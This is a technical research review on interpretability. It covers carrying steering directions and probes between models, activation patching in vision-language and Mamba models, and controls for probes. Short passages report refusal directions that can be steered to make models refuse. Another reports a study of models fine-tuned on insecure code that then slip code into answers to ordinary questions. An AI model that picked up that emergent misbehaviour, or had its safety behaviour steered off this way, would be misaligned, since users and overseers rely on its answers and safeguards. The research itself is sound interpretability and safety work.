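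Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Over all maps, pairs and seeds, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.67 for refusal and 0.45 for sentiment. But for refusal with the map from ordinary questions, coverage didn't predict which pairs would do well (rank correlation −0.05). A researcher can therefore use coverage to judge whether the prompts suffice, but not to choose a source model.

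The limited coverage of training prompts also explains why members of the same group found earlier that maps fail across subject areas. A map fitted on one of nine areas explained 48% of the variance on new prompts from that area, but on the other eight its predictions were worse than using each area's average activation. One map fitted on all nine explained 47%, so the models did correspond in the other areas.

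### What a recovery near 100% shows

High recovery is evidence of configural invariance, because a direction that has a certain effect in one model has the same kind of effect in another, but it is not evidence of metric invariance. Armstrong and colleagues gave every refusal direction the same length, then used each target's own direction to set the strength for that target. Gemma-2-27B refused half of the harmless prompts at a strength of 0.1 times the typical activation length, while Llama-3.1-8B needed 0.8, so the same relative strength had very different effects in the two models. The study also did not compare intercepts.

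The refusal result is also weaker evidence than 102% suggests. A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts learns where the target model places each kind, and the difference between the two is the target's own refusal direction. When Armstrong and colleagues built the direction inside the target from the same 32 prompts, it recovered 97%. The source model has to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts but need not use that distinction to refuse. For example, Mistral-7B's own direction made it refuse at most 20% of harmless prompts, yet with the full set of task prompts, every run from every source, including Mistral, recovered at least 67%.

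A shared distinction between harmful and harmless text would be enough to produce the refusal transfer, which Armstrong and colleagues take as a sign that the mechanism corresponds across models. They passed their random source direction only through the map from ordinary questions, so a useful further control would be to pass a direction from an untrained source through the map that includes task prompts.

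The correctness and sentiment results are more convincing because these properties are harder to find in the target's unlabelled activations. On ARC, the carried direction recovered 88%, while the main axis of variation among the target's answers recovered −14%.

Armstrong and colleagues transferred only linear directions and probes, and all 11 of their models are text transformers that read identical prompts. They did not test SAE features, circuits or other modalities. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) transfer safety directions from language models to visual generators, using a map fitted only on benign data. They report that the directions stay effective, which is a weaker result than full recovery, since a refusal direction at 54% is also effective. A comparison with the generator's own safety direction would show how much transfers.

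### How far coverage explains earlier failures

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small text models on insecure code. The models then inserted code into answers to ordinary questions. Subtracting a model's own "misaligned" direction reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length did almost nothing. Syed then used ridge regression to map the directions from one model to another. The mapped directions reduced the number of such answers by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 ordered pairs of models, but in all six a random direction had at least half as much effect.

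Poor coverage could explain why a carried direction does no better than a random one, but not why random directions suddenly worked. Their length may be one reason. The controls were as long as the mapped direction, so if the map stretches vectors, any vector of that length may disturb the model. When the test is whether a behaviour disappears, such a disturbance can be counted as a success. Syed excluded incoherent outputs, but milder damage would remain. Armstrong and colleagues fixed the length of their directions, and their main refusal test requires the model to produce a new behaviour, which random damage rarely causes.

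Agarwal (2026) transferred concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports the win rates as 71.0% for transferred directions, 68.0% for the target model's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline, with no significant advantage for the transferred ones. With the baseline as $E_0$, recovery would be 5.3 / 2.3, or 230%, mostly because the target model's own directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points.

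Agarwal also found that transfer degrades in models below about 1.7 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest targets recovered 97% and 102% of refusal when the map included task prompts, so small size alone doesn't prevent transfer. On ARC, however, the two smallest sources recovered between −25% and 89%, while all larger sources recovered at least 86%. The larger sources also had better coverage on ARC, so it is hard to tell whether size or coverage explains the difference.

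### Maps that can fit anything

A map that is too flexible can create a correspondence, just as a poor map hides one. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for the maps used in interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They proved that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can still lead to every possible output.

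A flexible enough map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can work like a lookup table. If each input has its own activation vector, the map can identify the input, look up the value the algorithm would compute, and, after a swap, return an activation that produces the required output. The same problem arises between two networks. If the source network's activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can calculate the target network's activations from that input, and the match shows only that both networks received the same input.

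Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on a task where the model completes sentences like "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to" (the answer is "Ann"). A nonlinear map reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia language models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm with trained models that were too small to learn the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

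These scores came from prompts outside the map's training data, so ordinary held-out data did not expose the problem. But IIA was low when the test prompts shared no names with the training prompts. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be crucial to such analyses. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the information linearly, but admit that they cannot formally justify this preference.

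Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that a claim about what a network computes depends on which maps count as admissible. They think generalisation and prediction are the right context for deciding this. They note that a rotation was enough to find the expected algorithm in a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, and that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model. But some small recurrent networks do store causal variables nonlinearly, so linearity is an empirical assumption that may not hold for a new architecture.

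*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes more safeguards, such as assigning separate parts of the network to separate variables and intervening on several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the risk but do not remove it.

Even linear maps can be too flexible. With 115 prompts and activation vectors of length 2,048, a linear map without a penalty can normally fit the training data exactly, even if the target activations are shuffled across prompts. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found a related problem when fitting models to data on biological representation. More flexible maps predicted better but made it harder to distinguish the right model from competing ones.

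### Choosing the map and the held-out data

A workable rule is to choose the map that best separates trained models from null models on new content. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the most flexible map scored nearly 100% on both trained and random networks, so it would lose to the linear map. In practice:

1. Start with no map if the models share a backbone, then try a rotation (if the spaces have the same size), then ridge regression. Go on to a nonlinear map only if that widens the gap between trained and null models.
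2. Fit the map on unlabelled pairs in the format that the tool reads, and report the coverage score. The limit of 0.95 comes from refusal in text models. ARC reached 88% recovery with an average coverage of 0.83, so a new tool needs its own limit.
3. Keep apart the inputs that define the tool, fit the map, choose its flexibility and provide the final score. The final set should contain new names, objects, speakers or scenes, not just new sentences or photographs of the old ones.
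4. Put the nulls through the same fitting procedure: untrained copies of both models, a random source direction, and target activations shuffled across inputs.

This rule favours linear maps. If one fails despite good coverage, the result is as ambiguous as low accuracy from a linear probe.

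## Testing activation patching on new architectures and on images

In a typical patching experiment on a text model, the experimenter corrupts the input by swapping a word, patches the activation at one token, and scores the result as the difference between two next-token logits. Each of these choices can fail on a new kind of model, and the failure looks like a finding, such as a layer that seems to do nothing or a peak in the patching effect at the wrong place.

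### Where the patch goes

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues showed vision-language models a banana recoloured blue and asked what colour it was. The models sometimes answered "yellow". The researchers wanted to know whether a model that does this fails to detect the blue, or detects it but answers from what it learned about bananas. They tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 objects in unusual colours.

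In the seven smaller models, linear probes decoded the colour with an AUROC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the network and about 0.99 by the middle. The probes' confidence differed by at most 0.02 between cases where the model answered from the image and cases where it answered from habit. The colour is therefore available inside the model even when the model doesn't use it to answer.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that, across the seven models, the share of answers that followed the image correlated at 0.847 with the gap between the two colours' logits at the final layer. Its correlation with encoding strength, measured as the distance between the activations for the recoloured and the ordinary image, was only 0.198. They conclude that these models encode images well but are poor at selecting between sources of information.

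The probe results support this better than the correlations do. An answer counted as following the image when the image's colour had the higher final logit, so a larger average logit gap in favour of that colour almost guarantees a larger share of answers that follow the image. The distances also have no common unit across models. They average 178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus and 3.8 in LLaVA-NeXT, which may only mean that DeepSeek-Janus has larger activations throughout. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.198 runs from roughly −0.65 to 0.83.

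To choose which layer to patch, they used the logit lens, which reads the residual stream at each layer as if that layer were the final one. They applied it at the last token and looked for the crossover where "blue" overtakes "yellow", which came on average between 36 and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. After using this crossover to pick the layer, they copied activations from a run on the yellow banana into a run on the blue one, using 100 images for each of nine models.

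| Positions patched | Answers that switched to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0–1% |
| All text tokens | 0–2% |
| All image tokens | 51–84% |
| Every position | 60–84% |

The last row would look much the same at any layer. In these models, the later layers receive only the residual stream. Copying all of it from the yellow-banana run puts them in exactly the state they had in that run, so the first word of the answer must also be the same. The 60 to 84% is therefore a total effect, the most that any patch could achieve on these images. It is useful for comparison with the other rows, but it is not evidence that the chosen layer is special.

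In seven of the nine models, image tokens alone reproduced at least 97% of the total effect. Steering gave a similar result. Adding a direction for "recoloured" at every position raised accuracy by up to 3.4 percentage points, while adding it only at the last token had no effect.

The exceptions were Qwen2-VL, where image tokens reproduced 70% of the effect, and InternVL2, where they reproduced 81%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the lower figures to architecture and point out that larger versions of both models reach 100%. But these two models also have the latest crossovers, at 71% and 66% of depth, compared with 57% and 37% for the larger versions. Their patches therefore went in deepest, where some of the colour information may already have moved to the text tokens. Patching all the models at the same series of depths would separate the effect of size from the effect of depth.

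### When the last token works

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, patched only the last position and found large effects. They used the same collection of recoloured objects and tested five models from three families. They kept the image the same in both runs, but asked "What color is this strawberry here?" in one and "What color is a strawberry usually?" in the other. At least 80% of the patching effect built up within a band of 7 to 16 layers, starting 52 to 76% of the way through the network.

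The results disagree partly because the studies varied different things between runs. Lietzow and colleagues varied the instruction about which source to use. If the image comes before the question and each position can attend only to earlier ones, the image tokens have identical activations in both runs, so patching them cannot change anything. The model has to bring the instruction to the last position before it can answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues varied the colour itself, which enters through the image tokens.

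However, Lietzow and colleagues also varied the image while keeping the question fixed. Last-position patching still restored the answer, again in a band that began at 52 to 76% of depth. So the layer matters as well. At the final layer, a patch at the last position must restore the answer completely, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. At an early layer the same patch does little, because later layers can still read "blue" from the image tokens and overwrite the patched information.

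Both groups tested LLaVA-NeXT, where Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' crossover lies at 40% of depth, earlier than any of Lietzow and colleagues' bands. Depth may not explain every case, since their example patches for Qwen2-VL were at layer 18 of 28 (64%). The two groups used different versions of Qwen and different scores, so only a sweep over layers in a single model would show whether a real conflict remains.

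Text models behave in much the same way. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) traced facts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played basketball". Patching the residual stream at the last token of the prompt had a negligible effect up to layer 46, after which the effect jumped to 1. In the earlier layers, the last token of the subject, "Jordan", mattered instead, as in GPT models. In a vision-language model, the image tokens correspond to the subject. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that last-token patching fails for vision-language models is therefore too broad, because they showed it only for the layers they patched.

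The contrast also determines which components look important. Lietzow and colleagues selected the attention heads with the strongest patching effects and then removed them:

| Runs used to select the heads | Models | Answers from memory that flipped | Answers from the image that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same image, different question | All five | 68–96% | 0.8–7.5% |
| Same question, different image | Two Qwen models, LLaVA-NeXT | 0.5–4% | 9–41% |
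| Same question, different image | Two PaliGemma models | 26–36% | 2–17% |

From the first row, they conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory. They consider the other rows consistent with this, because far fewer than 68% of the image-based answers flipped. But in three of the five models, the asymmetry reversed when the contrast changed. Some of the asymmetry in the first row probably arises because varying the question selects heads that carry out the instruction to use memory.

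### Noise or matched images

A photograph has no words to swap, so some researchers corrupt it by adding random noise to the image tokens. The noise commonly has three times the tokens' standard deviation, and therefore nine times their variance, so the image contributes only a tenth of the total variance. Neighbouring patches of a photograph also resemble each other, and independent noise destroys that resemblance. The network has probably never processed images like this in training.

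Zhang and Nanda give an example of the damage in a text model. GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", using heads that copy the name they attend to. On ordinary prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". After the names were swapped, they attended to the other name in the same way, but after noise was added, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored another group of heads, which steer the copying heads away from the wrong name. The patching effect was 1.04 after the swap and 0.49 after noise. These heads had the same function in the model in both cases, so in terms of the factor model, noise halved their score by lowering the loading.

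Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced noise with pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. In their method, NOTICE, the model has to choose between the two answers while activations from one image's run are patched into the other's. They applied it to BLIP, which processes images through separate cross-attention layers, and to LLaVA-1.5, which places image tokens in the same sequence as the text. In both models, only the last MLP layer stood out with noise, whereas the middle layers stood out with matched pairs. In BLIP, pairs made by editing a photograph with an image generator gave similar maps to the curated pairs.

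Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer the matched pairs, partly because middle layers also matter in text models. That argument assumes patching gives the same results on text and images, so it can't be used when testing whether it does. The text result they cite also came from noise, and in GPT-2 XL noise produced a sharp peak that word swaps flattened. Noise therefore doesn't distort patching in one predictable direction. The matched pairs have a weakness too, because two different photographs also differ in background, lighting and pose.

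NOTICE also found that the effects in LLaVA-1.5's later layers shifted to the "Assistant:" marker at the end of the prompt. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues got almost no flips from patching the last token in the same model, but their example patch for that model was at layer 12 of 32.

Some researchers still use noise. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether an object was present in a photograph, and added noise at three standard deviations to every image token. They checked that accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. This confirms that the noise removed the information the models needed, but a model can also guess because its internal computation has broken down.

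Liu and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the models. They identified components that were more active when a model reported an absent object, then scaled down the output of those components on ordinary images. On 400 new questions, false reports fell by 40 to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. Scaling down random components slightly increased false reports in the three models where they tried it. Noise can therefore locate components that contribute to false reports. It may have helped that they compared correct and false answers under the same noise, so any distortion common to both would cancel. Such distortion could still affect the results of a study that takes the location of a peak directly from a noise map.

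To compare the two kinds of corruption directly, an experimenter could use each to rank the components of the same model. They would then disable the top components from each ranking on new, uncorrupted images by replacing their outputs with outputs from unrelated photographs. The better ranking is the one whose top components, when disabled, damage the model's answers more. A stricter test needs a model in which the correct location is known in advance. For example, one could train a small vision-language model in which text tokens can attend to image tokens only at layer 10. Colour information then has to pass from image tokens to text tokens at that layer, so a sound corruption method should put the peak for attention there.

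### How to score the output

The logit difference compares two answers that must each be a single token, but a vision-language model might express the same answer with different tokens, such as "blue", "Blue" or " blue" with a leading space. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues looked for only one form, the image's colour ranked 170th on average among BLIP-2's possible next tokens, compared with 2.8 when they took the best of six forms. With the narrower metric, BLIP-2 would have seemed not to detect the colour.

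Probabilities cannot fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with swapped names, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Measuring probability therefore missed one of two heads known to work against the correct answer, although the logit difference revealed it. If corruption lowers the correct answer's probability even further in a new model, that model will seem to have fewer opposing components when effects are measured by probability.

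Researchers also filter their inputs, which can leave different inputs for each model. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies patching to models that send each token to a few of many specialised MLPs. It keeps a fact only if the true and false answers are single tokens and the clean and corrupted runs differ enough, and its filters are specific to each model. Lietzow and colleagues kept only images on which a model answered both questions correctly. This left 73 of 467 images for the smaller Qwen model and 212 for the larger one, so a difference between the two models' patching results could come from the images.

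Normalising the effect can also flip its sign when a model is wrong. Suppose the correct answer's logit minus the incorrect one's is −2 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run. Patching moves the difference from 0 to −1, towards the wrong answer, but dividing this raw effect of −1 by the total effect of −2 gives +0.5, which looks like support for the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues report that, in all five models, the raw effect of components supporting correct answers reverses when the model says an absent object is present. They explain that the patch pulls the output towards the model's answer in the clean run. The reversal is weak evidence about how false reports arise, because any component that passes on the clean run's signal would show it.

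### Models without attention

Mamba is a language model that reads text with a recurrent state instead of attention. In simplified form, each layer updates its state $h$ at token $t$ and produces an output $y$:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t.$$

The matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current input, which lets the model retain information selectively. A convolution before this step mixes each token with the three before it, and a gate afterwards scales the result. Mamba has a residual stream but no attention heads or MLPs, so researchers had to find substitutes for several patching operations.

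| Operation in a transformer | Substitute in Mamba | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the residual stream | The same | Same two sites: last subject token early, last prompt token late |
| Patch attention outputs | Patch the output of the convolution and recurrent state | Strong only at the late site, as in transformers |
| Patch MLP outputs | Patch the gate or the whole layer's output | Nothing is strong at the early site alone |
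| Stop one token from attending to another | Hide one token from all later tokens | Similar flow of information, but no separate result for the last token |

These results come from Sharma and colleagues, who ran Mamba-2.8b alongside Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. The third row shows a real difference between the architectures. In transformers, MLP outputs matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt, and no Mamba component follows that pattern. The last row shows a limit of the method. A transformer has a separate attention weight for each pair of tokens, which an experimenter can set to zero. Mamba blends earlier tokens into one state, and Sharma and colleagues found it difficult to remove a single token's contribution.

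They measured effects by probability and, for most components, restored ten layers at once. Both choices may exaggerate the effect at the subject. Zhang and Nanda found that in GPT-2 XL, effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Restoring ten layers together also gave a peak 1.59 times as high as the sum of the ten single-layer effects. Sharma and colleagues used the same procedure on Pythia, so the similarity between the models is better supported than the height of either peak.

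In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a three-name version of the John-and-Mary task in a 48-layer Mamba model. When they patched each layer's input at each position, layers 0 and 39 stood out. To find which layers move information between tokens, they fed corrupted values into the convolutions of every layer, then restored one layer at a time until accuracy was back to about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first they restored. Restoring layer 0 was unnecessary in 82% of cases, so it mostly processes each token separately.

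Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also found that the convolution in layer 39 shifts each name one position forward, so the information about "Mary" enters that layer's recurrent state at the token after "Mary". An experimenter who patched the state's input at the name, as one would in a transformer, would miss that information and might conclude that the layer ignores names.

Applying activation patching to Mamba required redefining the components, but not the word swaps or the next-token metric. In vision-language models, most layers are ordinary transformer layers, but the inputs and positions are new. The Mamba results support configural invariance for factual recall, except for the MLP's role. However, they come from one pair of text models, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that both have to recall a fact at the end of the subject because they process text from beginning to end. If so, the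 agreement would not extend to image generators or other models that don't process their input in order. Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

Text-to-image diffusion models produce a picture by running the same network many times, removing a little noise at each step, so a patch must specify a step as well as a layer and a position. A patch at one step out of 50 may have little effect because the other 49 still receive the original prompt. Lin and colleagues' survey reports that artistic style is spread over many layers of image generators. Researchers therefore need to sweep over steps before comparing that finding with the localised recall of facts in text models.

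### A patching protocol

1. **Check the two known results.** Copying the whole residual stream at any layer should reproduce the other run's next token, and so should copying the last position after the final layer. If either fails, the code has an error or the model has another route for information. Llama-3.2-Vision, for example, has cross-attention layers that read the image separately.
2. **Sweep before interpreting a null.** Patch the image tokens, the question tokens and the last token at a series of depths, both separately and together. A zero applies only to the layers and positions in the sweep. In a recurrent model, include the positions just after the token of interest.
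3. **Use two corruptions.** One should be a matched pair that differs only in the property under study. The other could be a pair of different photographs, or noise if nothing better is available. A peak that appears under only one of them belongs to the instrument until a removal test shows otherwise.
4. **Report the total effect.** Give the raw clean, corrupted and patched scores next to the normalised effect, and analyse inputs that the model gets wrong separately. Set a minimum total effect in advance, and don't normalise below it.
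5. **Compare models on the same inputs.** Report how many inputs each model's filter removed, and repeat the comparison on those that pass in both.
6. **Patch single layers first.** If the effects are too small and a window of several layers is necessary, report its width and use the same share of depth in both models.
7. **Confirm the peak by removal.** Disable the highest-scoring components on new, uncorrupted inputs and compare the damage with that from an equal number of random components.

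## Testing probes on different models and encoders

Patching needs an output to restore, but a probe needs only activations and labels, so researchers can train the same kind of probe on almost any network and measure its accuracy in the same unit. However, two encoders may represent a property very differently even when probes are equally accurate on both.

Suppose a probe has to detect whether a sentence is a question, and half of the sentences are. It scores 90% on both a text encoder and a speech encoder that processes recordings of the same sentences. The same kind of probe trained on the raw inputs scores 85% on text, because most written questions end in a question mark, but only 55% on sound. The text encoder therefore raised accuracy by 5 of a possible 15 percentage points (33%), and the speech encoder by 35 of 45 (78%). Even with a higher score of 92%, the text encoder would have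 provided only 47% of the possible improvement.

Plain accuracy is still the right measure for claims about what later layers could extract from the encoder, but the correction matters for claims about what the encoder itself contributes. The corrected score also depends on what counts as raw input. If a probe on a spectrogram scored 70%, the speech encoder's share would fall from 78% to 67%, so the researcher should use the strongest simple baseline in each modality.

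### Width, penalty and pooling

Like a linear map between models, a linear probe can normally fit any training labels if the activation vectors have more entries than there are examples. On new examples, a wider network can lower the probe's accuracy through overfitting, or raise it by giving the probe more functions of the input to combine. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrated the rise in accuracy in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They passed points on a square through a fixed random transformation and then an untrained network, and trained a linear probe to recover the two coordinates. At a width of about 100, the probe recovered them almost perfectly.

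They then probed image encoders for the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. With a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, the probe explained 88% of the variance in position for DINOv3, an encoder trained without labels, and 33% for an untrained copy. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the probe explained 66% for the untrained copy. A fixed penalty restricts the probe more when activations vary little, because the probe then needs larger weights. The same problem affects comparisons between any two encoders whose activations differ in scale.

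The pooling method changed whether the probe did better on people or animals. A probe on DINOv3's summary token, which collects information about the whole image, explained 89% of the variance for people and 87% for animals. A probe on the average over all patches explained 77% for people and 91% for animals.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks for probes. They gave every distinct word a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent text model from 2018:

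| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity can also change a comparison between representations. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer rely less on recognising words. However, selectivity is also lower when a model preserves the identity of its input, which isn't a defect.

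*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its new probe learned the random tags well enough to appear the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone.

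Images contain no recurring words, so a control for an image encoder has to use a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) bases its controls on position. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and patching succeeds more often for early positions. One control gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

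Shuffling within groups works in any modality. The groups could be speakers in an audio study or backgrounds in an image study. The resulting selectivities still aren't directly comparable across modalities, because a probe can memorise labels for 50 speakers more easily than for 10,000 words.

### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy although one needs far more examples to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without a model. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, and retrain it after each block. With $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks, the total is

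$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{block } i+1),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one.

If each of 1,000 examples has one of two labels, transmitting the labels takes 1,000 bits without a model. With a probe, the first 100 labels still take 100 bits. For encoder A, the probe learns quickly and the other 900 labels take 0.3 bits each, for a total of 370 bits. For encoder B, the next 400 labels take 0.9 bits each and the last 500 take 0.3, for a total of 610 bits. The probes predict equally well by the end, but the property is easier to learn from encoder A.

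In one of Voita and Titov's tests on ELMo's word vectors, a probe predicted random tags more accurately than real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode, against 173 for the parts of speech. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Code length also separated a trained first layer from an untrained one more clearly than accuracy did (192 against 294 kilobits, compared with 97.8% against 95.7%).

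Code lengths can be compared only when the labels and the number of examples are the same. Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and its results agreed with those of the online code. But they cite earlier work in which the variational code compressed image data poorly, so the online code is the safer choice for comparisons across modalities.

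| Correction | What it equalises | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-input baseline | How far the input gives the answer away | Width and pooling |
| Untrained copy | Architecture, width and pooling | Scale of the activations, unless the researcher tunes the penalty for each encoder |
| Control task | The probe's ability to memorise | Number and frequency of the groups |
| Description length | Credit for accuracy that takes many examples or a large probe | How easy the raw input is |

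### The Othello board

None of these corrections helps if the labels describe the property differently from how the model represents it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, compared with about 27% in an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% in the trained network, but barely outperformed linear probes in the untrained one. This suggests that the trained network represented the board nonlinearly.

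In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes on the same network then reached 99.6% accuracy.

The colour labels were hard for a linear probe to read because they combine two facts. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when $mp = 1$. A linear probe can read $m$ and $p$ but cannot multiply them, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can.

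Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses these directions. They added the directions to the residual stream to change the owner of a disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10, about the same as with Li and colleagues' more complicated method (0.12). *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) later reported training seven families of language models on the game, and presents its results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board.

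If another network stored absolute colours, a linear probe for "black" would score far higher on it than on Li and colleagues' network, although both networks represent the whole board. A probe for position could likewise score differently on a robot policy that stores positions relative to its gripper and an image encoder that stores them relative to the picture frame. Researchers should therefore try the same few codings in every model and choose between them on separate data. They should also run this search on the untrained copies, as with the choice of layer.

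### One protocol on several encoders

Kutluozen and colleagues provide the best recent example of applying a single protocol across encoders. They tested six vision transformers, trained in three different ways, and compared each with an untrained copy. Besides ordinary probes, which predict the objects' positions from the activations, they fitted regressions that predict the activations from the positions. In DINOv3, the positions explained only 18% of the activations' variance, although a probe could read the positions almost perfectly.

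The reverse score has a ceiling that differs between encoders, because twelve position values can explain at most the variance in the activations' twelve largest independent directions (their principal components). In one set of scenes, this ceiling was 61% of the variance for DINOv3. The positions explained 21% of the variance, or 35% of the ceiling, compared with 5% of the ceiling for an untrained copy. On photographs of faces, the raw reverse score was 0.192 for CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, and 0.170 for DINOv3. Each score was 28% of its encoder's ceiling, so the difference came from the overall spread of the activations.

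The two directions can also rank models differently. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, the variance that a probe explained rose from 86% to 91%, while the reverse score fell from 26% to 17%. Positions are easier to read from the larger model's activations but account for a smaller share of them. A low reverse score doesn't rule out a useful representation, because a property can occupy a direction with little variance or lie along a curve. The reverse score also depends on how researchers code the properties. In two of six pairings of an encoder with a standard test set, the coding determined whether the trained encoder or its untrained copy scored higher.

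Kutluozen and colleagues drew every scene in two styles, trained probes on one style and tested them on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for its untrained copy. The predictions were also on the wrong scale, so $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, fell as low as −58.8. After rescaling, $R^2$ was 0.16 for transfer one way and 0.31 for transfer the other way. The probe's direction partly carried over between styles but its unit did not, so metric invariance failed within a single encoder.

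*Beyond Decodability* (2026) also reconstructs activations from known properties, using the same settings and data split for nine speech encoders and three text encoders. It attributes the remaining differences between models to their representations, because the procedure was the same for every model. That inference is too strong, since one procedure can suit some models better than others. For example, a spoken word covers many frames, and the larger speech models have wider activations.

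*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) is better designed to find the cause of a difference. Two of its five multimodal models differ only in their image encoder, and two others share a speech encoder but have different language models.

Some model rankings stay the same when the probe changes. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), probes with a hidden layer were more accurate than linear ones on both LLaMA2-7B, a text model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, but accuracy was higher on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with either type of probe.

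### Decodable and used

A model can represent a property without using it, like the vision-language models that encoded a banana's blue color but answered "yellow". *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) looked for such cases in six vision-language models by training linear probes on each model's image encoder to distinguish altered pictures from the originals. The probes could detect the alterations even in pictures where they hardly affected the models' answers. Both versions of each picture were kept together in either the training data or the test data, so no probe was tested on a picture after training on its other version. The paper selected the 83 insensitive pictures using only Qwen3-VL, so the gap may be less typical of the other five models.

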